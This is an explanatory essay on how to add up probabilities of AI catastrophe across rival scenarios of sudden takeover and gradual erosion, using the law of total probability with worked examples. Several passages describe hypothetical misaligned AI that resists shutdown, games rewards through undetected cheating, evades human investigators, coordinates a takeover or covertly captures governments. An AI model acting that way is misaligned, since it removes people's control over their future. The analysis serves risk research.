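# Adding up rival AI catastrophe scenarios: sudden takeover, gradual erosion and the overall risk

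## Two pictures of an AI catastrophe and one number

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its own future. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one, but they disagree about how. Some expect AI systems to seize power over humanity quickly, while others expect people to hand over power gradually until they can no longer get it back. Even so, journalists and pollsters tend to ask for a single overall probability of catastrophe.

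*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines catastrophe broadly, with three end points that may overlap: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and permanent disempowerment. In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no real influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to regain it. Philosophers have also used other definitions. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) discusses four broad approaches, starting with a definition in terms of extinction. Permanent disempowerment would not count under that narrower definition.

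### Sudden takeover

In the older picture, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, causes abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the "decisive" hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

The stock illustration is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligence the harmless-sounding job of making as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it acts to stop people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips, and it takes factories and energy to make more. Two theses support the story. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not have better aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals make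 the same intermediate steps useful, above all staying in operation and gathering resources.

In Kasirzadeh's account, such a takeover begins with the creation of a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people want. The system gains control of computing resources, which make it more capable and so help it gain more. Each round leaves outsiders with less chance of stopping it, and no opposing feedback slows the process. The term "sudden takeover" covers any story in which AI systems seize decisive power over humanity in a short time, against human wishes, whether one system acts alone or a group turns on its users together.

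### Gradual erosion

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which no single system does the damage. Many AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, AI-made fakes have left rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments are too busy with their own crises to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one. This explains how a collapse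 could become worldwide better than it explains why nobody would ever recover from it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a sudden catastrophe. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems, through votes, purchases, strikes and so on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the larger reason is that the systems have never been able to run without people. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology tends to die out if it wrecks the communities that hold it.

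If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments no longer depend on people to do it. A company that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a country that holds back falls behind its rivals, so even those who dislike the trend have reason to join it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live on oil and similar revenues, need little from their citizens and so have little reason to listen to them. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion. If the state steps in and pays everyone an income, it gains leverage over the people who depend on it.

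In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have no part in the important decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, and they regard even the prosperous version as an enormous loss of human potential. Both outcomes could arise without any plot by AI systems, even if each system does exactly what its owner asked.

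Gradual erosion is the general term for scenarios in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, until the loss is permanent. Kasirzadeh's scenario is similar but ends in a collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, groups both accounts together and objects that in each, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that the scenarios are full of feedback that makes matters worse and contain none that slows things down, although people have often organised against technologies or redirected them. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and stop the process. They argue from incentives that competitive pressure would wear down resistance, but there is no past case of full replacement to support this.

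Whether a slow process can be a catastrophe depends on the definition. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes the word to mean "a single decisive event". By that definition, gradual erosion qualifies only if there is a point at which the loss becomes irreversible, even if nobody notices it at the time. The definition at the start of this section requires only that the loss be permanent and drastic, so it covers both sudden takeover and gradual erosion.

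### Takeoff speed, and why the pictures look like rivals

The two pictures go with different forecasts of how AI will develop. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months and a slow one years or decades, though even five years would be very quick by a parliament's standards. Forecasts also differ on whether power will be concentrated in one project or system well ahead of all others, or spread among many companies, countries and AI systems that stay roughly level. Several projects could in principle take off fast at the same time, but a fast takeoff makes concentration more likely, because a six-month lead matters much more if AI is transformed within those months than if the change takes twenty years.

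Sudden takeover relies on a takeoff that is both fast and concentrated, because a system has to pull far ahead before its rivals and the authorities can respond if it is to overpower everyone else. Gradual erosion relies on a slower takeoff with many actors. Competition drives it, and it takes time for firms to adopt the technology, workers to lose their jobs and the tax base to shift. *Gradual Disempowerment* explicitly assumes no sharp jump in capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

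An argument against one picture can therefore sound like an argument for the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, records two speakers who think a sudden, uncontrolled takeover is unlikely because engineers will build advanced AI gradually and under human guidance. Anyone who accepts this also accepts much of the setting in which gradual erosion would take place. The remedies also differ. Kasirzadeh wants both central controls, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for the decisive risk and a network of bodies that watch many sectors at once for the accumulative one. The two pictures may not strictly exclude each other, since a society that had already given up much of its influence might be easier to take over.

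### Personal probabilities

No one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from the frequency of past ones. Any figure is a personal probability, which measures how strongly someone expects an event given what they know. Someone who puts the probability at 10% is as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Two well-informed people can reach different figures without either making an arithmetic mistake.

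The figures may be bad. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, warns that such numbers can be mere guesses and that no validated model supports them. That is a serious complaint about the estimates, but it doesn't settle how someone who holds several of them should combine them. People can combine estimates correctly or incorrectly whether or not the estimates are good.

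That requires three terms, which a league football match can illustrate. A home win, a draw and an away win are *mutually exclusive* because at most one can happen. They are also *exhaustive* because one of them must happen, unless the referee abandons the match. Without the draw, the other two results are still exclusive but no longer exhaustive. A *conditional* probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true, such as the probability that the home manager loses his job if his team loses. A supporter might put this at 80% and still think defeat very unlikely. The manager might also lose his job after a draw or even a win.

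A fast, concentrated AI takeoff and a slow one with many actors are mutually exclusive, but they are not the only possibilities. AI might, for example, stall before it gets far beyond human ability. The probability of a takeover *if* takeoff is fast and concentrated is conditional, so someone can rate it high while doubting that such a takeoff will ever happen.

### What P(doom) leaves open

P(doom) is the popular name for a person's overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Published figures run from below 0.01% to above 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from people answering different questions, which is King's (2024) main complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)*.

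The label does not specify which outcomes count. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. But a participant in an online discussion, *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, points out that permanent disempowerment is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, even though many people would not call it doom. Someone with a low P(doom) may therefore expect humanity to lose control of its future but not count that as doom.

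People often leave out the time period too. Some mean the next ten years and others mean this century. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. One reader of King's essay replied that the period mattered less when the classic scenario was a fast takeoff with one decisive winner, since nearly all of the risk would then fall in the first few years after human-level AI. It matters a good deal when slower threats are included, because a ten-year limit may exclude most of the risk from gradual erosion but almost none of the risk from sudden takeover.

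In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which is much shorter. The article also quotes David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, on how society is handing AI more and more power. If that process left everybody alive but nobody in charge, it would not count toward an estimate of extinction risk.

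A P(doom) given on its own may or may not be conditional on someone building human-level AI, and it seldom comes with any assumption about how governments respond. It also doesn't show which route to catastrophe the person has in mind. Two people may both answer 20%, one thinking only of a takeover and the other only of erosion. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a reader poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for an overall P(doom) after two narrower questions. It warns that the overall figure may not be the sum of the two earlier answers, because some respondents may also count much higher inequality as doom.

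The overall risk is the probability of existential catastrophe by any route, without assuming any particular kind of world. The dispute is over whether sudden takeover and gradual erosion can both count towards this risk if they belong to different worlds, and whether the risk can be high when only one of those worlds will turn out to be real.

Those who think the rival scenarios can be added up point out that nobody knows which kind of world we live in. They say an estimate of the overall risk therefore has to include the danger in each possible world, whether the catastrophe would be sudden or gradual. They argue that if the danger is serious in every world that might be real, it is serious overall.

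Critics object to adding the risk of sudden takeover to the risk of gradual erosion. They say the two scenarios contradict each other, so anyone who adds them either counts one risk twice or inflates the total with a scenario that their preferred one rules out. They also say that someone worried about AI who can always switch between the two will never have to lower their estimate of the overall risk.

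## How the weighted sum works

Sudden takeover and gradual erosion can both count towards one overall risk, even if they belong to different kinds of world. They can be combined using a standard theorem, the law of total probability. An analyst first divides the future into kinds of world, called branches, exactly one of which must turn out to be real. The analyst then gives each branch a weight, which is the probability that it is the real one, and a conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying each branch's weight by its conditional risk and adding up the results gives the overall risk.

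### Two branches

Let F stand for a fast, concentrated takeoff, not-F for every other possibility, and D for an existential catastrophe by any route. The expression P(D|F) means the probability of D given F, which is the conditional risk in F. The law is then:

P(D) = P(F) × P(D|F) + P(not-F) × P(D|not-F)

Take an invented example, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy and are not an estimate of the real risk. Someone gives F a probability of 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for not-F. They think the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 if F is real and 0.3 if it isn't. Then:

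P(D) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.36

The weighted sum gives an overall risk of 36%. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 300 would have a fast, concentrated takeoff, and half of those, 150, would end in catastrophe. Of the other 700, 30%, or 210, would also end in catastrophe, bringing the total to 360. No future belongs to both groups, so the sum doesn't count any of them twice.

Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, a book that first appeared in German in 1933, proves the law in a few lines from one axiom and one definition. The axiom is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The definition is that P(D|F) equals P(D and F) divided by P(F), as long as P(F) is above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(F) gives:

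P(D and F) = P(F) × P(D|F)

The same holds for not-F. Every catastrophe happens either in F or in not-F and never in both, so by the axiom:

P(D) = P(D and F) + P(D and not-F)

Replacing each term on the right with its product gives the law. In the example, the two terms are 0.15 and 0.21. Each is a joint probability, which is the probability that two things are both true.

Kolmogorov motivated the axioms with experiments that people can repeat many times, such as tossing a coin. But the proof uses only the axioms, so it also applies to personal probabilities that obey them. The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that someone whose probabilities break the addition rule would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

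### More than two branches

The same proof works for any number of branches. If they are B1, B2 and so on up to Bn, then:

P(D) = P(B1) × P(D|B1) + P(B2) × P(D|B2) + … + P(Bn) × P(D|Bn)

The branches must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is real, so their weights add up to 1. An introductory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the branches "scenarios" and presents the method as "divide and conquer". It is often easier to judge how dangerous each scenario would be than the overall danger directly.

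Not-F is worth dividing further because it covers worlds that have little in common, from a slow takeoff with many actors to a world in which AI stalls. The person in the example might assign a probability of 0.5 to the slow takeoff, with a conditional risk of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 to everything else in not-F, with a conditional risk of 0.05. These contribute 0.20 and 0.01, for the same total of 0.21 as before. If the total had been different, the person would have had to correct either the finer numbers or the original conditional risk of 0.3 for not-F.

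D must also mean the same thing in every branch and cover the same period. If someone counts only extinction under F but also counts permanent disempowerment under not-F, the sum is not the probability of either outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against directly combining estimates with different time horizons or end-point criteria.

### Branches and routes

A branch is a kind of world, while a route is the way a catastrophe happens. Either route can occur in either branch, but the two are easy to confuse because sudden takeover usually goes with F and gradual erosion with a slower takeoff. A takeover could happen in not-F if, for example, many AI systems acted together against their users. Gradual erosion could happen in F if the leading AI stayed obedient while people handed it one decision after another.

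Suppose in the example that sudden takeover has a probability of 0.45 in F and 0.10 in not-F, while gradual erosion has 0.05 in F and 0.20 in not-F. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by the weights gives the joint probabilities in the table, where the conditional probabilities are in brackets.

| Branch | Sudden takeover | Gradual erosion | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (weight 0.3) | 0.135 (0.45) | 0.015 (0.05) | 0.15 (0.50) |
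| Not-F (weight 0.7) | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.21 (0.30) |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.36 |

The rows group the catastrophic futures by branch and the columns group the same futures by route, so the row totals and the column totals both add up to 0.36. Each future is counted under only one route, which requires a rule for classifying cases where erosion helps bring about a takeover.

Takeover is the bigger danger in this example, at 0.205 against 0.155 for erosion, because a third of its risk comes from not-F. Someone who treated F as "the takeover world" and not-F as "the erosion world" would still get the right total, but they would put takeover at 0.15 and erosion at 0.21 and conclude that erosion was the bigger danger. That mistake could matter a great deal if they were deciding which danger to work on.

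Some models of AI risk cover only one route. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to show how failures combine in systems such as nuclear power plants. In their model, a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
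- People build an AI that can start this process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on these conditions. Doing so would give an estimate for one form of sudden takeover, not for the overall risk. They also assume, for the purposes of the model, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. This excludes any gradual erosion that leaves people alive and comfortable.

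### Why the total stays between the branch risks

The overall risk is a weighted average of the conditional risks, so it can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. Replacing every conditional risk in the sum with the highest one, M, makes no term smaller, so the new sum is at least as large as the original. The new sum is M times the total of the weights, which is 1, so the overall risk is at most M. The same argument with the lowest conditional risk shows that the overall risk is at least that.

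The limit always holds for a finite number of branches. With infinitely many, it can fail under some versions of probability theory. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti discovered this in 1930, according to *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015). The exception doesn't affect forecasts that divide the future of AI into a handful of scenarios.

In the example, the overall risk lies between 30% and 50% whatever the probability of F, so the person could reach 51% only by raising their estimate of the risk in at least one of the two kinds of world. More generally, a total above 50% requires a conditional risk above 50% in at least one branch.

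This limit applies to a branch's total risk from all routes. If a branch has a 0.3 probability of ending in takeover and a separate 0.3 probability of ending in erosion, its conditional risk is 0.6. So someone's estimate of the overall risk can be above 50% even if they don't think any single route is more likely than not in any branch.

Uncertainty about which branch is real also can't push the overall risk above the highest conditional risk or below the lowest. If the conditional risk is 0.2 in both F and not-F, the overall risk is 0.2, however sure the person is about which one is real. Not knowing what kind of world we live in is therefore no reason by itself to be more pessimistic or more optimistic. Those who add up the rival scenarios are right that if the danger is serious in every world that might be real, it is serious overall.

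The limit is useful when someone has conditional risks but no weights. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median estimate of the probability of this by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Anyone who accepts both figures, and thinks the risk with moderate progress is somewhere in between, must put the overall probability between 2% and 10%, however likely they think rapid progress is. But these are group medians, so no single expert may hold both views, and the question leaves out any loss of control that doesn't kill people on that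 scale.

### What gives a low or a high total

Very different beliefs can lead to the same total. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the third row is the running example.

| Weight of F | Risk in F | Risk in not-F | Sum | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 + 0.04 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.055 + 0.045 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.21 | 36% |
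| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 + 0.16 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 + 0.49 | 70% |

The second row has a conditional risk above 50% but a total of only 10%, because F is unlikely. Someone who gives F a weight of 0.3 and is certain that F ends in catastrophe gets 30 percentage points of risk from F. To reach a total of 70%, they would also need a conditional risk of about 57% in all the other worlds taken together.

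*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. In the paper, the figure is an illustrative input, not an estimate. If someone accepted 75% as the conditional risk in F and gave F a weight of 0.3, F would contribute 22.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The total would then pass 50% only if the conditional risk in not-F were above about 39%.

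The same scenario includes a safety regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. This cuts the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. So the conditional risk in a branch can be an average over different policies. Someone who thought that F had only two versions, full-speed and regulated, and that they were equally likely would put the risk in F at 57.5%.

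Economists have published a sum of this kind. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start with the probability p1 that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people. If it does, p2 is the probability that AI takes over the most important decisions. If AI takes over, p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they are not, p4 is the probability that the AI can't correct its goals when something goes wrong later. Their total is:

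p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

The factor (1 − p3) restricts the second term to AI whose goals were good at first, so the two terms cover mutually exclusive cases. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the total is about 19%, from a 25% chance of takeover and a 75% chance of doom if one happens. Another illustration gives about 20%, from a 30% chance of takeover and a 65% chance of doom if one happens. Although the totals are almost equal, the policies that would help could differ, and so would the economic prospects if all went well.

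Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk if it never reaches this level or never takes over. They count people voluntarily handing decisions to AI as a takeover, so the sum already includes much of gradual erosion, and the assumption is less drastic than it looks. But the sum leaves out harm from weaker systems and deliberate misuse by people. In the illustration where all four probabilities are 0.5, the branches with no takeover have a combined weight of 75%, so an existential risk of only 4% in those branches would add 3 percentage points to the total.

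### The argument for a high total

The argument that the overall risk is high has three premises:

1. The branches form a partition.
2. The weights are sound.
3. The conditional risks are high in the likely branches.

The conclusion follows, but the size of the total depends on the weights and conditional risks. If some branches have a combined weight of 0.8 and each has a conditional risk of at least 0.6, together they contribute at least 0.48. That is a very high risk of existential catastrophe, though just under one half.

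Only the claim that F and not-F form a partition can be made true by definition. It holds as long as F has a clear boundary. For example, "fast" might mean going from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, and "concentrated" might mean a lead of at least six months. Every possible future then falls into either F or not-F. Not-F is a catch-all, which makes the partition easy to define but also makes the conditional risk in not-F hard to judge.

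The weights depend on forecasts of how AI will develop, such as whether AI systems will speed up AI research and whether competitors will be able to catch up. The law can rule out inconsistent weights, such as a set that adds up to 1.2, but it can't show that 0.3 is a better weight for F than 0.1 or 0.6. People who agree completely about how dangerous each world would be can still get different totals because they assign different weights.

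The conditional risks probably need the most argument, and each branch needs its own. Reasons to expect a superintelligence to resist being switched off may support a high risk in F, but they do little to show that people in a slow takeoff would permanently lose their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step towards an existential catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. In particular, showing that a loss would be permanent takes more evidence than showing that it would be severe. Someone who accepts the partition and the weights can still reject a high total by arguing that the conditional risks are low. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey appears to hold that view, at least about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.

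### The same sum with different branches

The branches don't have to be about takeoff. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the future by whether AI brings about a disaster on the scale of civilisation, which they label C. They call it a catastrophe, but humanity may recover from it, so it isn't necessarily an existential one. E stands for reaching any of their three end points: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Their formula, in slightly simpler notation, is:

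P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not-C)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three end points if the disaster happens, so 1 − Q is the risk given C. The last term covers end points that humanity reaches without any such disaster, for example through a gradual loss of influence. By the definition of conditional probability, this term equals P(not-C) × P(E|not-C), so the formula is the law of total probability for two branches.

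The running example fits this formula if every sudden takeover involves a disaster and no gradual erosion does. Suppose the probability of a disaster is 0.41 and, if one happens, humanity has an even chance of avoiding all three end points. The disaster branch then contributes 0.205 and the other branch 0.155, for the same total of 0.36. Real scenarios would not divide so neatly between the branches. Kasirzadeh's scenario builds up slowly but ends in a collapse, so it would belong to the disaster branch. An AI system that seized power without violence might belong to the other one.

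Sienicki and Sienicki call their formula an accounting identity and give no numbers for it. It doesn't require the causes of the two terms to be independent. Competition between companies could make both a disaster and a gradual loss of influence more likely, and a disaster could speed up the loss of influence. The terms still don't overlap, because every future either contains the disaster or doesn't. Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that nobody drop the last term without explicitly assuming its probability is zero. In the example, dropping it would cut the overall risk from 36% to 20.5%.

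They also warn against judging safety measures by the conditional risk alone. Suppose better safeguards cut the probability of a disaster from 0.41 to 0.20, mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would have recovered from, and 0.15 of the remaining 0.20 leads to one of the three end points. The disaster branch now contributes 0.15 to the overall risk instead of 0.205, so if the other branch is unchanged, the safeguards have made the world safer. Yet the conditional risk given a disaster has risen from 50% to 75%, which on its own would make the safeguards look like a failure.

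## When the scenarios overlap or follow one another

One society could go through both gradual erosion and sudden takeover, for example by giving up influence to AI over twenty years and then losing the rest in a week. The two scenarios exclude each other only if they are defined so that no future counts as both. Critics who say they contradict each other are usually thinking of the conditions that suit each one best, which do conflict because a takeoff can't be both fast and slow.

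However, humanity can permanently lose control of its future only once, so each possible future should count toward the overall risk at most once, no matter how many things go wrong in it. Three hard cases show how to apply this rule.

### Erosion that makes a takeover possible

Suppose companies and governments hand so much work to AI that few people understand how anything runs. People have lost a lot of influence but could still win it back. Then AI systems seize power, and they succeed only because nobody is in a position to stop them.

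Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes something close to this in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. In his scenario, training rewards AI systems for high scores, including those gained by undetected cheating, so the systems come to pursue high scores or something closely related. By then they work throughout the economy and run an army of robots. An AI assigned to report misconduct may raise the alarm, but human investigators can't follow what the other systems are doing and find nothing wrong. One system starts to take over and the rest join in. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that systems from different companies would act together. Greenblatt thought that if a takeover did happen, it would probably be for a reason they hadn't discussed.

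Erosion and takeover overlap in this case because both contribute to the same catastrophe, much as the earlier damage and the final trigger do in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, a 2026 review by Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, uses the term "semi-competing risks" for two events of which only one can rule out the other, as death rules out a later stroke. Likewise, a completed takeover rules out further erosion because people have no influence left to lose, but partial erosion leaves a takeover possible and may make it easier.

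The rule for overlapping events is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts every future that belongs to both A and B twice, so the last term takes it away once.

In the running example, 205 of 1,000 futures end in takeover and 155 in erosion. Suppose that 60 of the 205 takeovers would have failed if erosion hadn't weakened society first. Let A be the futures that end in takeover and B the futures in which erosion was essential to the catastrophe. B then contains 155 + 60 = 215 futures, and:

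P(A or B) = 0.205 + 0.215 − 0.06 = 0.36

Without the subtraction, adding the 21.5% for erosion to the full 20.5% for takeover gives 42%, which counts those 60 futures twice. The 21.5% is still the right figure for deciding how much to spend on preventing erosion, because stopping erosion would also stop the 60 takeovers that depended on it.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives the overlap only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning that one is true wouldn't change the probability of the other. Here, multiplying would put the overlap at about 4.4% instead of 6%, and the total at 37.6%. Even if the size of the overlap is unknown, the total is at least the larger of the two probabilities, 21.5%, and at most their sum, 42%.

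Medical researchers use the same rule when they combine several outcomes into one. *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes*, a paper on predicting patient outcomes, gives the example of the risk that someone will need a ventilator, need intensive care or die. A patient who has all three outcomes counts once. According to the paper, such a combined risk is appropriate only for people who don't need to tell the outcomes apart, and the same applies to an overall AI risk.

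### A takeover that nobody notices

In the second case, AI systems capture governments over ten years, following a plan they keep from the public. They draft the laws, brief the ministers and help friendly candidates win office. Officials still sign everything, and most people never find out that anything has changed.

A plot that unfolds over ten years has features of both routes. It is deliberate and against human wishes, like a sudden takeover, but it happens step by step, like gradual erosion. On a strict reading it may be neither, because ten years is too long for a sudden takeover, and the plot causes more of the damage than the gradual replacement of people by AI. The analyst has to decide how to classify this single process.

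Suppose 30 of the 1,000 futures in the running example end this way, and the original figures counted them as takeovers. The table shows the results of each way of classifying them.

| Quiet capture counts as | Takeover | Erosion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.36 |
| Erosion | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.205 | 0.185 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.175 | 0.155 | 0.33 |

The first two rows give the right total. The third counts 30 futures twice, and the fourth leaves them out. Leaving them out is just as easy as counting them twice if one person estimates violent takeovers and another estimates harmless-looking economic change. Moving the 30 futures from takeover to erosion also makes erosion the bigger danger, although only their classification has changed.

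An analyst should therefore choose a rule for classifying scenarios before making any estimates. One option is to classify by intention, so that any loss of control that AI systems planned counts as a takeover. This suits people who work on the goals of AI systems. Another is to classify by speed, which suits people who want to know how much warning there would be. Either works if everyone contributing an estimate uses the same rule.

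### What Greenblatt's 40% includes

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt put the probability of a "misaligned AI takeover" at around 40%. He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in Greenblatt's view implied a much lower risk. Another participant asked in how much of the other 60% humanity would have a significant share of all the resources within reach, and in how much people would be left with a few "server racks".

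Greenblatt replied that he counts a future as a takeover if the AIs gain their resources in ways that people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate. The takeover need not be violent, and many people might survive with some property. A carefully planned capture of governments qualifies if citizens and leaders would strongly object once they understood it. So he would put the quiet capture described above in the first row of the table.

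He does not count futures in which misaligned AIs end up with everything through trade. In his example, people know they can't make AIs that fully share their aims, and they pay the AIs wages. The AIs form a cartel that stops competition from driving those wages down, and in time they own most of the wealth, although no human meant to hand it over. If people permanently lost their influence this way, it would be gradual erosion, so it belongs in the overall risk even though it is not part of the 40%.

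The omission makes little difference to Greenblatt's own total. He accepts that AIs could disempower humanity without a misaligned takeover, leaving aside AIs that people have chosen as their successors, but considers this too unlikely to change how he talks about the risk. A 5% chance, for instance, would apply only to the 60% of cases without a takeover, so it would add 3 percentage points and raise his total from 40% to 43%.

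The other participant's estimates imply a very different overall risk, about 92%. They put the chance of extinction at 15–30% and expected most of the rest, perhaps 90%, to be permanent disempowerment. The total hardly changes across the 15–30% range, because they expected nearly every future without extinction to end in disempowerment.

Part of the gap between 43% and 92% may come from definitions. Greenblatt looks at how the AIs got their power, while the other participant looks only at whether individual humans end up with at least whole stars, or the equivalent in computing power. That participant argued that AIs far more capable than people could follow any rule about fair dealing and still take nearly everything. By the whole-stars test, a future in which everybody lives comfortably on Earth and AIs own the rest of the universe is a catastrophe. A third participant disagreed, saying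 it would be no tragic loss if people flourished in 10% of the galaxy and AIs used the rest for their own purposes.

The participants also disagreed about what AIs would do. The third participant thought permanent disempowerment would require AIs' concern for people to fall within a narrow range, enough to spare them but too little to respect their wishes, so extinction or a very good future seemed more likely. The second replied that AIs seem on course to be about as well aligned with humans as humans are with each other, and that such AIs would not give people even 1% of the future just because people were here first. This disagreement is about the conditional risk itself, so choosing a definition can't settle it.

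Adding up figures from this exchange without regard to their definitions gives a meaningless total. The second participant's estimates imply a probability of about 63–77% for permanent disempowerment without extinction, which together with Greenblatt's 40% for takeover comes to more than 100%. The two people hold different views, but the sum would be wrong even if they agreed, because a takeover that leaves people alive and powerless belongs to both categories. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also published overlapping figures.

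Greenblatt later put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%" on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel had asked about anything people would recognise as a takeover if they were still around. That question has a deadline and leaves the meaning of "takeover" open, so the slightly lower figure doesn't show that Greenblatt had become more optimistic.

### A world that escapes takeover and later erodes

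In the third case, there is no takeover, perhaps because the safety measures worked. People then spend decades handing over the economy and the government to AI, until they can't get them back. The routes are successive here because erosion can complete the loss of control only if a takeover hasn't already happened.

Let T be a catastrophe by takeover and G a catastrophe by gradual erosion. The probability that one or the other happens is:

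P(T or G) = P(T) + P(not T) × P(G|not T)

This is the law of total probability again, with T and not-T as the two branches. The conditional risk in T is 1, because the takeover is itself the catastrophe. In the running example, takeover accounts for 0.205 of the futures and leaves 0.795. Erosion ruins 0.195 of those that are left, so the sum is:

0.205 + 0.795 × 0.195 = 0.205 + 0.155 = 0.36

In the example, the probability that erosion actually causes the catastrophe is 0.155, and the probability that it does so if there is no takeover is 0.195. Erosion's standalone risk is the probability that it would lead to catastrophe if no other route did so first. This risk is also 0.195 if the futures lost to takeover would otherwise have been as prone to erosion as the rest.

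Adding the standalone risk of erosion to the risk of takeover gives 0.205 + 0.195 = 0.40, which is too high because it counts some futures twice. If nothing ever stopped it, erosion would ruin 155 of the 1,000 futures that had no takeover and 40 that did, or 195 in all. The takeover risk already includes those 40, because people in them lost control to a takeover before erosion could take it from them.

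The error is small in this example because both risks are moderate. With standalone risks of 0.7 and 0.6, simple addition gives 1.3, which is impossible for a probability. If the two are independent, the correct total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

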